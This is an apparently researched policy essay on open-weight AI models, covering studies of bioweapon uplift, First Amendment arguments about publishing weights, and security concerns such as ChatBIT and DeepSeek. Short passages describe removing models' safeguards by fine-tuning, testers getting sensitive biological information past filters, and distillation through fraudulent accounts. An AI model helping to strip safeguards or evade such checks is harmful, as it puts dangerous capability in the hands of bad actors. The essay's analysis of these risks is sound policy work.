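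In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biology experts and 50 students answered questions about five stages of making a biological threat. Half of each group could use GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, those with GPT-4 scored higher on average, by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift", too small to be statistically significant.

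The two studies were weak evidence of safety, although opponents of restriction could reasonably say that they were the best available measurements and that neither found a clear effect. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noted that small samples can detect only large effects, and that critics had disputed a statistical correction without which OpenAI's result would have been significant. Both studies also tested planning or information, not whether anyone could carry out the plan.

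These studies are also difficult to apply to open weights. Some of RAND's teams struggled to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and a group added later that knew language models well scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams. Those results come from chatbots behind a company's filters, but someone with published weights can remove the safeguards. OpenAI's experts, the group that gained more, used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, which is closer to an open model.

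Later studies were larger or longer, and their results seem to conflict. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports on 57 people with little biology experience who worked on difficult problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, they also beat experts who had no AI. Almost 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

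Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested in a laboratory whether models help novices do biological work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models, with the models' filters for dangerous requests turned off. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks similar to those involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence, without being taught how. In the group with models, 5.2% finished the three core tasks, against 6.6% of the group without, a difference that could easily be chance. The group with models got further through most of the intermediate steps, and the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

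Both findings can be true, because a model can supply knowledge more easily than hands-on skill. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on the need for that skill. Their example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the complex chemistry for a bomb. Making a bomb is different from making a virus, and one success is little evidence of how many people fail. Still, five of the 76 novices without a model completed the core tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial, so some beginners can manage the hands-on work.

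Both trials used closed-weight models from 2025 or earlier. If open models trail closed ones by less than a year, anyone can now download a model at least as capable.

### Developers' tests of their own open models

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss model in August 2025, it tried to find out what the most malicious users could do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes "malicious fine-tuning", in which OpenAI's staff trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it web browsing and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, and for hacking they trained it on security contests.

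This approach assumes that the attacker has removed the safeguards, which answers one of the main complaints about the earlier studies. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. Compared with other open models, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish.

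The comparison with o3 was more cautious, because OpenAI tied it to a fixed level of danger. The baseline objection applies to the comparison with other open models, and each release in a series could look harmless when judged that way. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, and people may find better ways to adapt the model after its release.

Despite such testing, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with existing tools. It proposes stricter testing, including an outside audit, for open models more capable than the best closed ones. This would put the most effort into releases that have no comparable model as a baseline.

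### Academics who wanted some models withheld

Kapoor, Bommasani and Seger disagreed less than their reputations suggest. Seger and colleagues wanted to keep only some highly capable models closed at first, and they defined highly capable models as systems that perform a broad range of mental tasks at least as well as people. They thought that publishing them might become safe as society grew more resilient, which is close to the fifth step of the marginal-risk framework. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss was also the kind of assessment they had asked for, because it covered what the model could do after hostile fine-tuning.

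The two groups disagree about how much weight to give forecasts. Kapoor and Bommasani's group asked for evidence about particular threats, and such evidence mostly concerns models that already exist. Seger and colleagues wanted rules ready before a dangerous model appeared. A government that acts on forecasts alone may restrict useful models for years because of a danger that arrives late or never.

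Leading researchers were divided. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was one of the best-known defenders of open models. In 2024 Bengio and Hinton supported California's SB 1047, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it.

### What openness leaves unchanged

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker doubted both sides' assumption that openness would greatly spread control of AI. In *Open (for business)* (2023), they granted that open models can make AI easier to inspect, reuse and adapt. But they argued that a handful of companies dominate the supply of the computing power, data, human labour and software tools that a large model needs. They also argued that large companies can use talk of openness to resist regulation and to get outside developers to use their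 products.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* reports that Meta needed 3.3 million hours of chip time to train the Llama 2 models. At the early 2024 rental price of $1.80 an hour, that would cost about $6 million. The largest Llama 3.1 model took far more computation. A university laboratory can download and adapt such a model but can't afford to train one like it, so academics mostly study whatever companies decide to release.

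Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors partly agreed. They thought that open models could increase competition among companies that build applications and let more people decide how a model should behave, but that these models were unlikely to reduce concentration in computing and specialised chips. They also pointed out that developers of open models lack the user feedback that developers of closed models rely on to improve them.

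Widder, West and Whittaker's argument counts against promises, such as Casado's to the Senate, that open weights by themselves will democratise AI. It is not a reason to forbid the publication of weights, because a ban would leave the same companies holding the chips and give outsiders less to study.

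## Civil-liberties groups, code as speech and concentrated power

American civil-liberties groups mostly agreed with the academics that the evidence of marginal risk was thin, and some also argued that the US Constitution limits the government's power to stop anyone from publishing model weights. This constitutional argument dates from the 1990s, when several of the same groups fought government controls on encryption.

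### Four pages of encryption code

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Its source code, the text that programmers write and read, filled fewer than four printed pages. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence to "export" the code, the paper describing it and even his instructions in plain English. Under later Commerce Department rules, putting such code on the internet counted as exporting it, but printing it in a book did not.

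Bernstein sued in 1995 with the backing of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and Privacy International supported him on appeal. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) relied on evidence that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations.

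The two judges therefore treated the licence as a prior restraint, meaning a rule that blocks publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that such rules are unconstitutional. This one failed because officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse, no deadline applied once an application reached the president, and no court could review a refusal. The government said it was regulating only what the code did. The judges answered that speech keeps its protection even when it also has a function. Judge Thomas Nelson, who dissented, saw source code as a tool for building an encryption machine and thought very few people wanted it for discussion rather than use.

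### Why the ruling is weak precedent

The majority wrote, "We do not hold that all software is expressive," though people in Silicon Valley often remember the case as establishing that code is speech. The majority gave no opinion on object code, the 0s and 1s that a computer runs. It also didn't have to weigh a serious threat to national security, because the government hadn't argued that publishing Snuffle would cause direct and immediate danger.

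The opinion also has no legal force. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government loosened its rules before the rehearing took place. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Bernstein challenged the remaining rules and lost in 2003 because the judge held that he lacked standing to sue.

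The other encryption case, the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), is still binding in four states. Lawyers from the ACLU of Ohio represented Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor who wanted to post encryption code on his course website. The judges unanimously held that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech covers source code. But they applied intermediate scrutiny, under which the government may restrict speech to serve an important interest if it can show that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it. They added that national security can outweigh free speech, and sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether it did in this case.

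### The argument applied to weights

On 25 March 2024 a group of American organisations and academics suggested in a letter to the Commerce Department that courts might treat weights like encryption code. CDT (2024) developed the idea two days later in a filing to NTIA. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Source code is speech.
2. Model weights are like source code.
3. So the First Amendment protects people who publish weights.
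4. A law that requires a licence before publication is a prior restraint, which courts rarely allow.

Its supporters overstated the precedents. CDT wrote that the Sixth Circuit had found that the government failed to justify its rules, but the judges had left that question open. The letter's footnote quotes the Bernstein opinion as saying that encryption software must be viewed as expressive, but an ellipsis replaces part of the sentence. The missing words, which matter a great deal for model weights, limit the statement to software "in its source code form" and as cryptographers use it.

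The premise that code is speech is true of some source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, reads the cases as showing only that something can be both code and speech. He quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who objected to the Junger ruling because everything conveys information about itself. In Kerr's example, the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand it to someone, but nobody thinks that handing over a padlock is speech.

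Courts can also uphold restrictions on code that counts as protected speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it. In 2016 a third appeals court declined to block federal restrictions on posting design files for 3D-printed guns, over the dissent of a judge who relied on *Corley*.

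### Are weights like source code?

Bernstein wrote Snuffle himself, partly to make a political point. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, a related kind of program, and Snuffle showed how easily anyone could turn a hash function into encryption. Nobody writes model weights this way. A developer chooses the data and method, but training sets the numbers, which the developer couldn't have predicted. The developer's choices may express a view, as an editor's choice of articles does, but the developer can also describe them in words without publishing the weights.

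People can't read model weights. The Bernstein majority thought source code was distinctive because programmers write it for other people to read. CDT admitted that weights "are not code" and that this might prove important. Rozenshtein prints a short program for a toy model next to a list of its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the program, but even an expert can't tell what the numbers mean by looking at them.

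Public Knowledge, which campaigns for open technology and signed the March letter, weakened its own side's comparison. In the group's filing, *Comments of Public Knowledge*, Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips (2024) wrote that publishing weights alone is closer to giving away compiled software than to releasing open-source software. Compiled software is object code, which the Bernstein majority declined to rule on.

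CDT answered that weights may be more expressive than encryption code, because they reflect a vast amount of human writing or imagery. It argued that people "read" weights by running the model, and that the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information. This argument is appealing because the law clearly protects music files, whose numbers nobody can read either. But a music file reproduces a person's performance, whereas a model writes new text in response to its user's requests, so CDT's argument depends on whether that new text is speech.

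Scholars disagree about whether the law should protect model output. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that models have no intentions, so their output isn't speech and users have no right to receive it. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson had argued in 2023 that the law should protect the output for the sake of its users. Lemley and Henderson also signed the March letter. Rozenshtein accepts that users may have some right to use a model, but points out that most of them use closed models or reach a model through the cloud, so they don't need the weights. His argument is weaker for people who run their own model because they don't trust the cloud.

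Weights also do something when a computer runs them. Rozenshtein sees them mainly as instructions to a machine. CDT's comparison to a very complex database is technically more accurate, because a separate program does the multiplying. The difference probably won't decide a case, since a judge can ask what people use the file for, and nearly everyone who downloads weights wants a working model.

Researchers who publish weights for other researchers have the best case. EleutherAI, for example, published its checkpoints so that others could study them. People who do so learn from the numbers themselves, and a court could hear evidence of this, as the judges in Bernstein's case did about cryptographers. Meta would find it harder to show that the millions of people who downloaded Llama were taking part in a scientific exchange. If the second premise holds at all, it probably holds only for some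 publishers.

### Licences and national security

Even if the First Amendment protects model weights, the government can regulate them. The Bernstein majority objected to a licence without clear criteria, deadlines or judicial review, and a new law could include all three. CDT advised NTIA on this point and ranked the options by how likely they were to violate the First Amendment, as the table shows.

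| Type of rule | CDT's view | What would help it survive in court |
|---|---|---|
| Licence before publication | Presumed unconstitutional | Clear criteria, time limits and quick review by a court |
| Duty to disclose information about a model | Depends on who must disclose what | Covering only commercial publishers and undisputed facts |
| Duty to assess and manage risks | Doubtful if it touches what a model may say | Covering what a model does, not what it expresses |
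| Rules for particular uses, such as hiring or lending | Much less concern | Building on existing civil-rights law |
| Prosecution of illegal use or deceptive marketing | Little or no concern | |

CDT was unsure how courts would treat a duty to report to the government before release. A court might see it as informal pressure on a developer not to publish, or as a reasonable way for officials to learn about a danger in time. CDT also doubted that a threshold based on training compute could survive a court challenge, because compute isn't clearly related to any specific risk.

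National security is the best-known exception to the rule against prior restraint, but it is narrow. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two of the justices in the majority would have allowed a restraint only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case after a newspaper published similar information, since there was little left to protect. The government would face the same problem if it restrained a developer when another had already published an equally capable model.

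The Supreme Court has deferred to the government more readily in recent cases. In 2010 it upheld a law against giving terrorist groups expert advice, even on peaceful methods. In January 2025 it upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. Neither law stopped anyone from publishing to the whole world, so the rulings don't settle whether the government could require a licence to release weights. But they make it more likely that judges would accept a restriction on a model if tests showed that the model helped beginners make a biological weapon. The dispute about marginal risk therefore still matters under the constitutional argument, which mainly puts the burden of proof on the government.

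Some people who favour restrictions take the constitutional obstacle seriously. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine model licensing and the classification of AI research, and find that the Constitution significantly constrains what the government can do. Scher works at MIRI, which had asked for limits on publishing weights. On the other side, the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that favours new technology, argues in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) to NTIA that the First Amendment restricts the government's power to limit both the publication and the use of open models.

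Whether weights are protected expression was still an open legal question when Trevino and Nikolich (2026) explored it in *Securing the Weights*. In the summer of 2026, thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quoted Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who wanted well-chosen test cases to establish that making, distributing and using advanced AI are protected. Ball thought advocates needed to get beyond the "code is speech" slogan.

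### Private models and censorship

A second argument for open weights rests on privacy rather than the First Amendment. People who run a model on their own computer can ask it about an illness, a legal problem or their politics without leaving a record on a company's server. In May 2025, for example, an American judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright lawsuit brought by *The New York Times*.

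The Bernstein majority had made a similar point about encryption, which it thought could restore some of the privacy people had lost to electronic communication. Garcia and colleagues quoted the writer Cory Doctorow, who argues that nobody can build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except the forbidden ones, and that the closest anyone can get is a computer that spies on its owner. The group expected very strict requirements on AI to likewise harm privacy and free speech.

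A model that people run themselves is also harder to censor. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. Within weeks the American company Perplexity had trained it further to answer them and published the result. The example supports the defenders of open weights, but the same access to the weights lets other people remove a model's refusals to help with crimes.

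The privacy argument is strongest for models that people can run at home. A model that needs many expensive chips will run in a data centre even if its weights are public, and most of its users will have to trust whoever runs it. A law that restricted only the largest models would therefore do little harm to individuals' privacy at first, though home computers are improving and smaller models are becoming more capable.

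### Checking the power of a few companies

Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, warned that closed models mostly reflected the existing power of a few leading companies and could prolong it. CDT worried that those companies would decide what knowledge and expression people could get through AI. It also warned of algorithmic monoculture. If most employers screen applicants with the same model, a person whom the model marks down unfairly may be rejected everywhere.

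Open weights help with the first of these worries, since people can alter a model whose answers they dislike. They do less about monoculture, because thousands of companies may build on the same free model and inherit its faults. CDT also conceded that open source can strengthen a large company, as the free Android system did for Google, but argued that Apple and Microsoft would have been even more dominant without it.

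The groups knew that companies were using openness for their own ends, a problem Widder, West and Whittaker had described. According to Tech Policy Press's *NTIA's Balanced Approach Supporting Open Foundation Models While Tackling AI Misuse*, the Federal Trade Commission shared the concern, recognising that open models could help competition and privacy but warning companies against using temporary openness to build up power.

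### The letter of 25 March 2024

CDT and Mozilla organised the March letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), which 23 organisations and 24 academics sent to Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. The signatories included the EFF, Public Knowledge, the Open Technology Institute, Creative Commons, EleutherAI and the National Fair Housing Alliance. They also included Chamber of Progress, which technology companies fund, and the free-market R Street Institute. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research at the time, signed as an academic at McGill University.

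The signatories mainly asked the government to sustain the benefits of open models, base policy on clear evidence of marginal risk, and choose narrow remedies for well-defined harms. They thought that enforcing civil-rights and consumer law, for example, would do more good than broad restrictions on general-purpose software. They wanted better measures of risk than training compute, and a chance for the public to comment if the Commerce Department proposed export controls on models. They also wanted the agencies responsible for competition, civil rights and science to have a say alongside those responsible for national security.

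The signatories gave the constitutional argument only a few words and a footnote. That was probably wise, since many of them had no interest in free-speech law but could agree on marginal risk, a concept they took from the paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors. They also granted that openness is not always beneficial and can make risks worse.

### Which limits the groups accepted

NTIA received 332 comments, according to NTIA. Those from the civil-liberties groups show that they differed about what should replace a ban.

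The ACLU's *In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court is Unanimous* had celebrated Junger's victory. In 2024 the ACLU did not sign the March letter, and its joint filing with other rights groups emphasized discrimination. The ACLU's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) lists harms from systems already in use, such as tenant-screening software that confuses people with similar names. The groups valued openness mainly because it helps outsiders audit such systems. They wanted systems independently audited before use and regularly afterwards, and withdrawn if their risks were too high and could not be reduced. These measures would restrict people who use a model more than those who publish it.

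Garcia and colleagues thought that closed systems should carry extra duties because they escape public scrutiny. They were willing to reconsider product liability, which makes the maker of a defective product pay for the harm it causes. For open models they suggested a safe harbour, which would give developers who completed testing and certification some protection from lawsuits. The tests would be similar to those Seger and colleagues wanted, but under the safe harbour a developer who skipped them would risk lawsuits instead of a ban.

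Trivedi and Meysenburg thought that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks, but wanted the same rules for open and closed models, plus a liability scheme for insecure software that wouldn't discourage open development. Common rules can work against open models if they include duties that a publisher of weights cannot perform, such as monitoring users.

CDT didn't rule out future restrictions either. It wanted the government to watch for models that crossed a threshold of material marginal risk, and accepted that this might require information from developers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had supported Bernstein in the 1990s, was also cautious. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, it asked NTIA to consider the advantages and disadvantages of each degree of openness. In July 2024 NTIA advised against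 restrictions for the time being, which Public Knowledge called "an important policy landmark".

### European digital-rights groups

European digital-rights groups wanted more duties on the developers of foundation models. In July 2023, early in the final negotiations on the AI Act, about 150 organisations published a joint statement. They included the Brussels-based network European Digital Rights (EDRi), the international group Access Now and the Berlin-based AlgorithmWatch. Most of the demands concerned people on whom AI is used. The groups wanted bans on face recognition in public places and on predictive policing, limits on AI at borders, and a right to complain and get redress.

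The rights groups asked for clear obligations on the companies that supply general-purpose AI, so that smaller firms and users wouldn't carry burdens better suited to the original developer. They feared that a powerful developer would otherwise escape responsibility for faults that only it could fix. GitHub, EleutherAI and the other open-source groups asked for nearly the opposite in their July paper. Both sides were worried about small organisations, but the rights groups were thinking of small companies that buy models from large ones, and the open-source groups of small groups of volunteers that publish them.

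EDRi was also campaigning against an EU proposal that could have forced messaging services to scan private messages for child abuse images. It saw the proposal as an attack on encryption, and its arguments were much like the EFF's. The European groups were therefore not simply more willing to trust governments.

American and European groups differed partly because their governments were asking different questions. NTIA wanted to know whether to restrict the publication of weights, so American groups discussed the freedom to publish. EU lawmakers were deciding which companies a proposed law on product safety and fundamental rights should cover, so an exemption for open models looked like a possible loophole to people who had spent two years trying to strengthen the law. When American rights groups wrote about tenants and job applicants, as in the ACLU's joint filing, their demands were close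 to the European ones.

American and European law also differ. The First Amendment restrains only the government, and American courts begin by presuming that a prior restraint is invalid. The European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but lets governments limit it where necessary for purposes such as public safety. In a 1991 case about a former British spy's memoirs, the European Court of Human Rights held that the convention doesn't forbid all prior restraints, though judges must examine them with great care. European governments can also have a duty to protect people's rights against private companies. A European group that opposed a licence requirement for weights would have had a much weaker constitutional argument than CDT. A group that wanted duties on developers could present them as a way of protecting rights.

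## Defence and national security, a shared aim with opposite conclusions

American courts are more likely to accept national security than any other reason for restricting model weights, but people who worked in defence disagreed about whether the government should restrict them. Nearly all of them wanted the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. Some concluded that published weights help China's military, so the government should control them. Others concluded that without American open models the world would build on Chinese ones, and that the American military needed models it could run on its own closed networks.

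### What each argument assumes

The case for control grew out of US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, in force since October 2022. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, urged the government to stop chip smuggling. A published model gets around the restrictions because someone else has already done the computing needed to train it. Training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model would have taken 10,000 Nvidia A100s, which are among the restricted chips, at least 20 weeks, but a Chinese laboratory could download the finished model in a day.

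Supporters of openness worried more about who would supply everyone else. Nick Clegg, then Meta's policy chief, predicted that one open standard for AI models would spread through the world's technology, manufacturing and finance, and that it would be China's if America dropped out. The military had another reason to want open models. Many of its computers have no internet connection, so they can't use a model that runs only on a company's servers.

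| Argument | Premise | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Control | China's military wants American open models | It chooses Chinese ones |
| Control | They give it something it can't get elsewhere | Other open models work as well |
| Control | A ban on publishing would keep them out of its hands | It steals the weights, or copies the model another way |
| Openness | Supplying the world's free models brings lasting influence | Users can switch suppliers cheaply |
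| Openness | American companies would publish strong models if the law let them | They keep their best models closed anyway |
| Openness | The military needs published weights for its closed networks | Companies install closed models there under contract |

### ChatBIT, a Chinese military adaptation of Llama

The case for control had its first real test on 1 November 2024, when Reuters published *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). The report described a paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. The researchers had turned a Llama model with 13 billion parameters into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering military questions. Meta's terms forbade military use, and a company spokeswoman called the Chinese army's use unauthorised,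 but Meta had no practical way to stop it.

Chinese researchers adapted Llama through ordinary fine-tuning. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), a study for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, describes how they leave the original weights unchanged and train small extra sets of numbers alongside them. ChatBIT's makers fine-tuned it on 100,000 records of military dialogue.

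The best-known claim about ChatBIT's ability is misleading. Reuters wrote that it outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. Cheung makes clear that the figure refers to Vicuna-13B, a rival chatbot that American university researchers had made from Meta's first LLaMA. Vicuna's makers had claimed that it reached about 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, not GPT-4, in an informal test that used GPT-4 as the judge.

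ChatBIT beat Vicuna on scores that measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text. A model trained on military dialogue should do well on military reference texts, so these scores are weak evidence of its value to an officer. In one example, ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not. The researchers didn't say whether anyone had put the tool into service, and Reuters could not confirm what it could do.

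Meta's Joelle Pineau dismissed the 100,000 records as "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens in a normal training run. This comparison is unfair to the Chinese researchers, because fine-tuning uses far less data than the original training. Vicuna's makers had used only about 70,000 conversations to fine-tune their model.

ChatBIT got nearly all its general language ability from Llama, and the researchers added the military material. But they could probably have replaced Llama without much trouble, because the Chinese companies Baichuan and Alibaba had both published models of about the same size in 2023, trained on much more Chinese text. According to Cheung, Chinese researchers complained that a shortage of Chinese data limited Llama.

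It isn't even clear which Llama they used. Reuters named Llama 2 but gave the release date of the first LLaMA, and Cheung also calls the model Llama 2 while describing the first one's training data. If it was the first, Meta had never offered the weights to the general public, and the researchers may have relied on the leak. Either way, no proposed threshold would have covered the model. With the trillion training tokens that Cheung gives, the usual formula yields

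6 × (1.3 × 10^10) × 10^12 ≈ 8 × 10^22 FLOP

Llama 2 had twice as many tokens, which gives about 1.6 × 10^23. The strictest cap in the treaty proposals, 10^24, is about six times that.

Other Chinese researchers used Llama 2 in simulations. A team at the state aircraft maker AVIC had it choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while a second program made the moment-to-moment adjustments, and this raised the simulation's score by 25 to 31%. Researchers at the arms maker NORINCO used it to direct simulated troops. These projects show interest from the Chinese military, but they don't show that it gained a weapon it would otherwise have lacked.

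William Hannas of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Reuters that he saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar" because Chinese and American scientists worked together so much. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, drew the opposite conclusion and cited the Reuters story in support of the ENFORCE Act, a bill to extend export controls to AI systems.

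By 2026 the Chinese military could get better models from Chinese developers. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes a July tender for an army cyber training centre that required DeepSeek, and another military project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. So the premise that American open weights give China's military something it can't get elsewhere was weak in 2024 and is much weaker now. It could become true again if an American company published a model well ahead of the Chinese ones.

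### Llama for the American military

On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors, which its terms had also barred until then. Meyer (2024) reports in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* that Lockheed Martin was using Llama to write code and analyse data, and that Oracle was adapting it to summarise aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, was fine-tuning it to help plan operations and identify adversaries' weak points.

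Meyer doubts that Meta acted because of ChatBIT, since assembling that many partners would take more than a few days. The announcement still served as an answer to the report. Clegg's post used the term "open source" 13 times, and Meta dismissed the Chinese use of one outdated model as irrelevant compared with China's own spending on AI.

Scale AI offered Defense Llama only inside restricted government systems and said it had trained the model on military doctrine and the laws of war. The company's advertising included a sample answer about choosing bombs to destroy a building, and weapons experts told The Intercept that the answer was worthless. The experiments on both sides of the Pacific were at an early stage.

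The military didn't strictly need published weights for this, because a company can install a model on a closed network without releasing it to the public. On 7 November Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that American defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude, a closed model, through Palantir's software on a government cloud cleared for secret data.

A company that keeps its model's weights private may have a say in how the military uses the model. In February 2026 the US government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a government holding the weights doesn't depend on a supplier's policies or its financial survival. This is a good reason for an army to want its own copy,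 but not by itself a reason for everyone else to have one, because the government could buy the weights under a contract that gives up the supplier's right to object. Published weights save the government that negotiation, provided that someone publishes a good enough model.

### Who had something to sell

Most of the companies in this debate gained from the position they took. Palantir sells software that connects AI models to an organisation's data, so a wide choice of cheap models helps it, and it worked with both Meta and Anthropic. In July 2026 it joined Nvidia and Meta in the industry letter on open weights, which warned that restrictions could "drive innovation overseas" (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Scale AI sold both Defense Llama and the data services behind it. Meta had already invested in Scale AI when it opened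 Llama to the military, and it bought 49% of the company in 2025. Lockheed Martin and Oracle wanted government contracts, whichever model they used.

The think tanks RAND, CSET, CNAS and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) had no models to sell. They published research on AI and security, but none took a side as an institution. CSIS and CNAS accept donations from defence contractors. CSET and RAND have had large grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also paid for much of the work on AI safety. The funders' interests differ, and they don't predict individual researchers' views well. Greg Allen of CSIS had doubted that an American ban would work, and Hannas thought China would get the technology anyway.

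McCaul and the other members of Congress had no product to sell either, although a hard line on China was popular in both parties and carried little political risk for them.

### The shock of DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1 under a permissive licence. R1 works through a problem step by step before it answers, and it roughly matched OpenAI's o1, a closed model that was then one of the best in the world. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call".

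Much of the shock came from a figure of less than $6 million for training. DeepSeek had calculated it for V3, the model from which it made R1:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 an hour ≈ $5.6 million

This covers only the final training run, not salaries, failed experiments, the purchase of the chips or the further training that turned V3 into R1. Grogan compares it with Amodei's forecast that training a leading model would soon cost $5 billion to $10 billion, and says the difference refutes the American companies' story about costs. The comparison exaggerates, but V3 was still cheap to train. It uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and learned from about 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a third of the AI Act's threshold and a thirtieth of the one in President Biden's executive order.

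Both camps thought DeepSeek's R1 proved them right. Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment" and, because anyone could download it, a "profound gift to the world". Amodei wrote that month that it made chip controls more important, since DeepSeek could do far more with more chips. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained on its models' answers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, still said that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source, and it released its open-weight gpt-oss models that August.

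R1 weakened the case for restricting American weights in particular, since a Chinese company had now published an equally good model. DeepSeek also released six smaller models trained to imitate R1. It had built two of them on Llama, which gave some support to the case for restriction, but it had built the other four on Alibaba's Qwen.

According to the venture capital firm a16z, which had wanted this reaction, lawmakers quickly saw after R1 that American open models needed support. The dates suggest that R1 changed the reasons for federal policy more than its direction. NTIA had advised against restrictions in July 2024, and the Commerce Department had excluded published weights from its AI Diffusion Rule, an export control, a few days before R1 appeared. Until then officials had mostly said that the danger was unproven. Afterwards they also said that America had to compete, and the Trump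 administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models for that reason.

### Stealing, publishing and copying

Some people who worried about China moved freely between closed and published weights, but controlling them means solving different problems.

The danger with a closed model is theft. The developer and the government both want to keep the weights secret, so the government can help by vetting staff, testing defences or requiring a licence before the company moves the weights to a data centre abroad. In May 2024 researchers at RAND listed 38 ways to attack the systems that hold weights, from bribing employees to exploiting software flaws. Stronger security can make all of these attacks harder, but the developer has to maintain it for as long as the model is worth stealing.

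Guards and passwords cannot keep a model's weights secret if its developer wants to publish them. The government can only forbid publication in advance, which might violate the First Amendment. It therefore makes sense to protect closed weights and leave published ones alone, as the Commerce Department did, provided that the closed models are clearly better. As open models catch up, protecting closed weights brings less benefit.

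A rival can also copy a closed model's abilities without obtaining its weights. It sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. In a joint report with the House's China committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) relied on federal findings that major Chinese developers had done this through fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where a request comes from. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that three American security agencies named six developers in September 2026.

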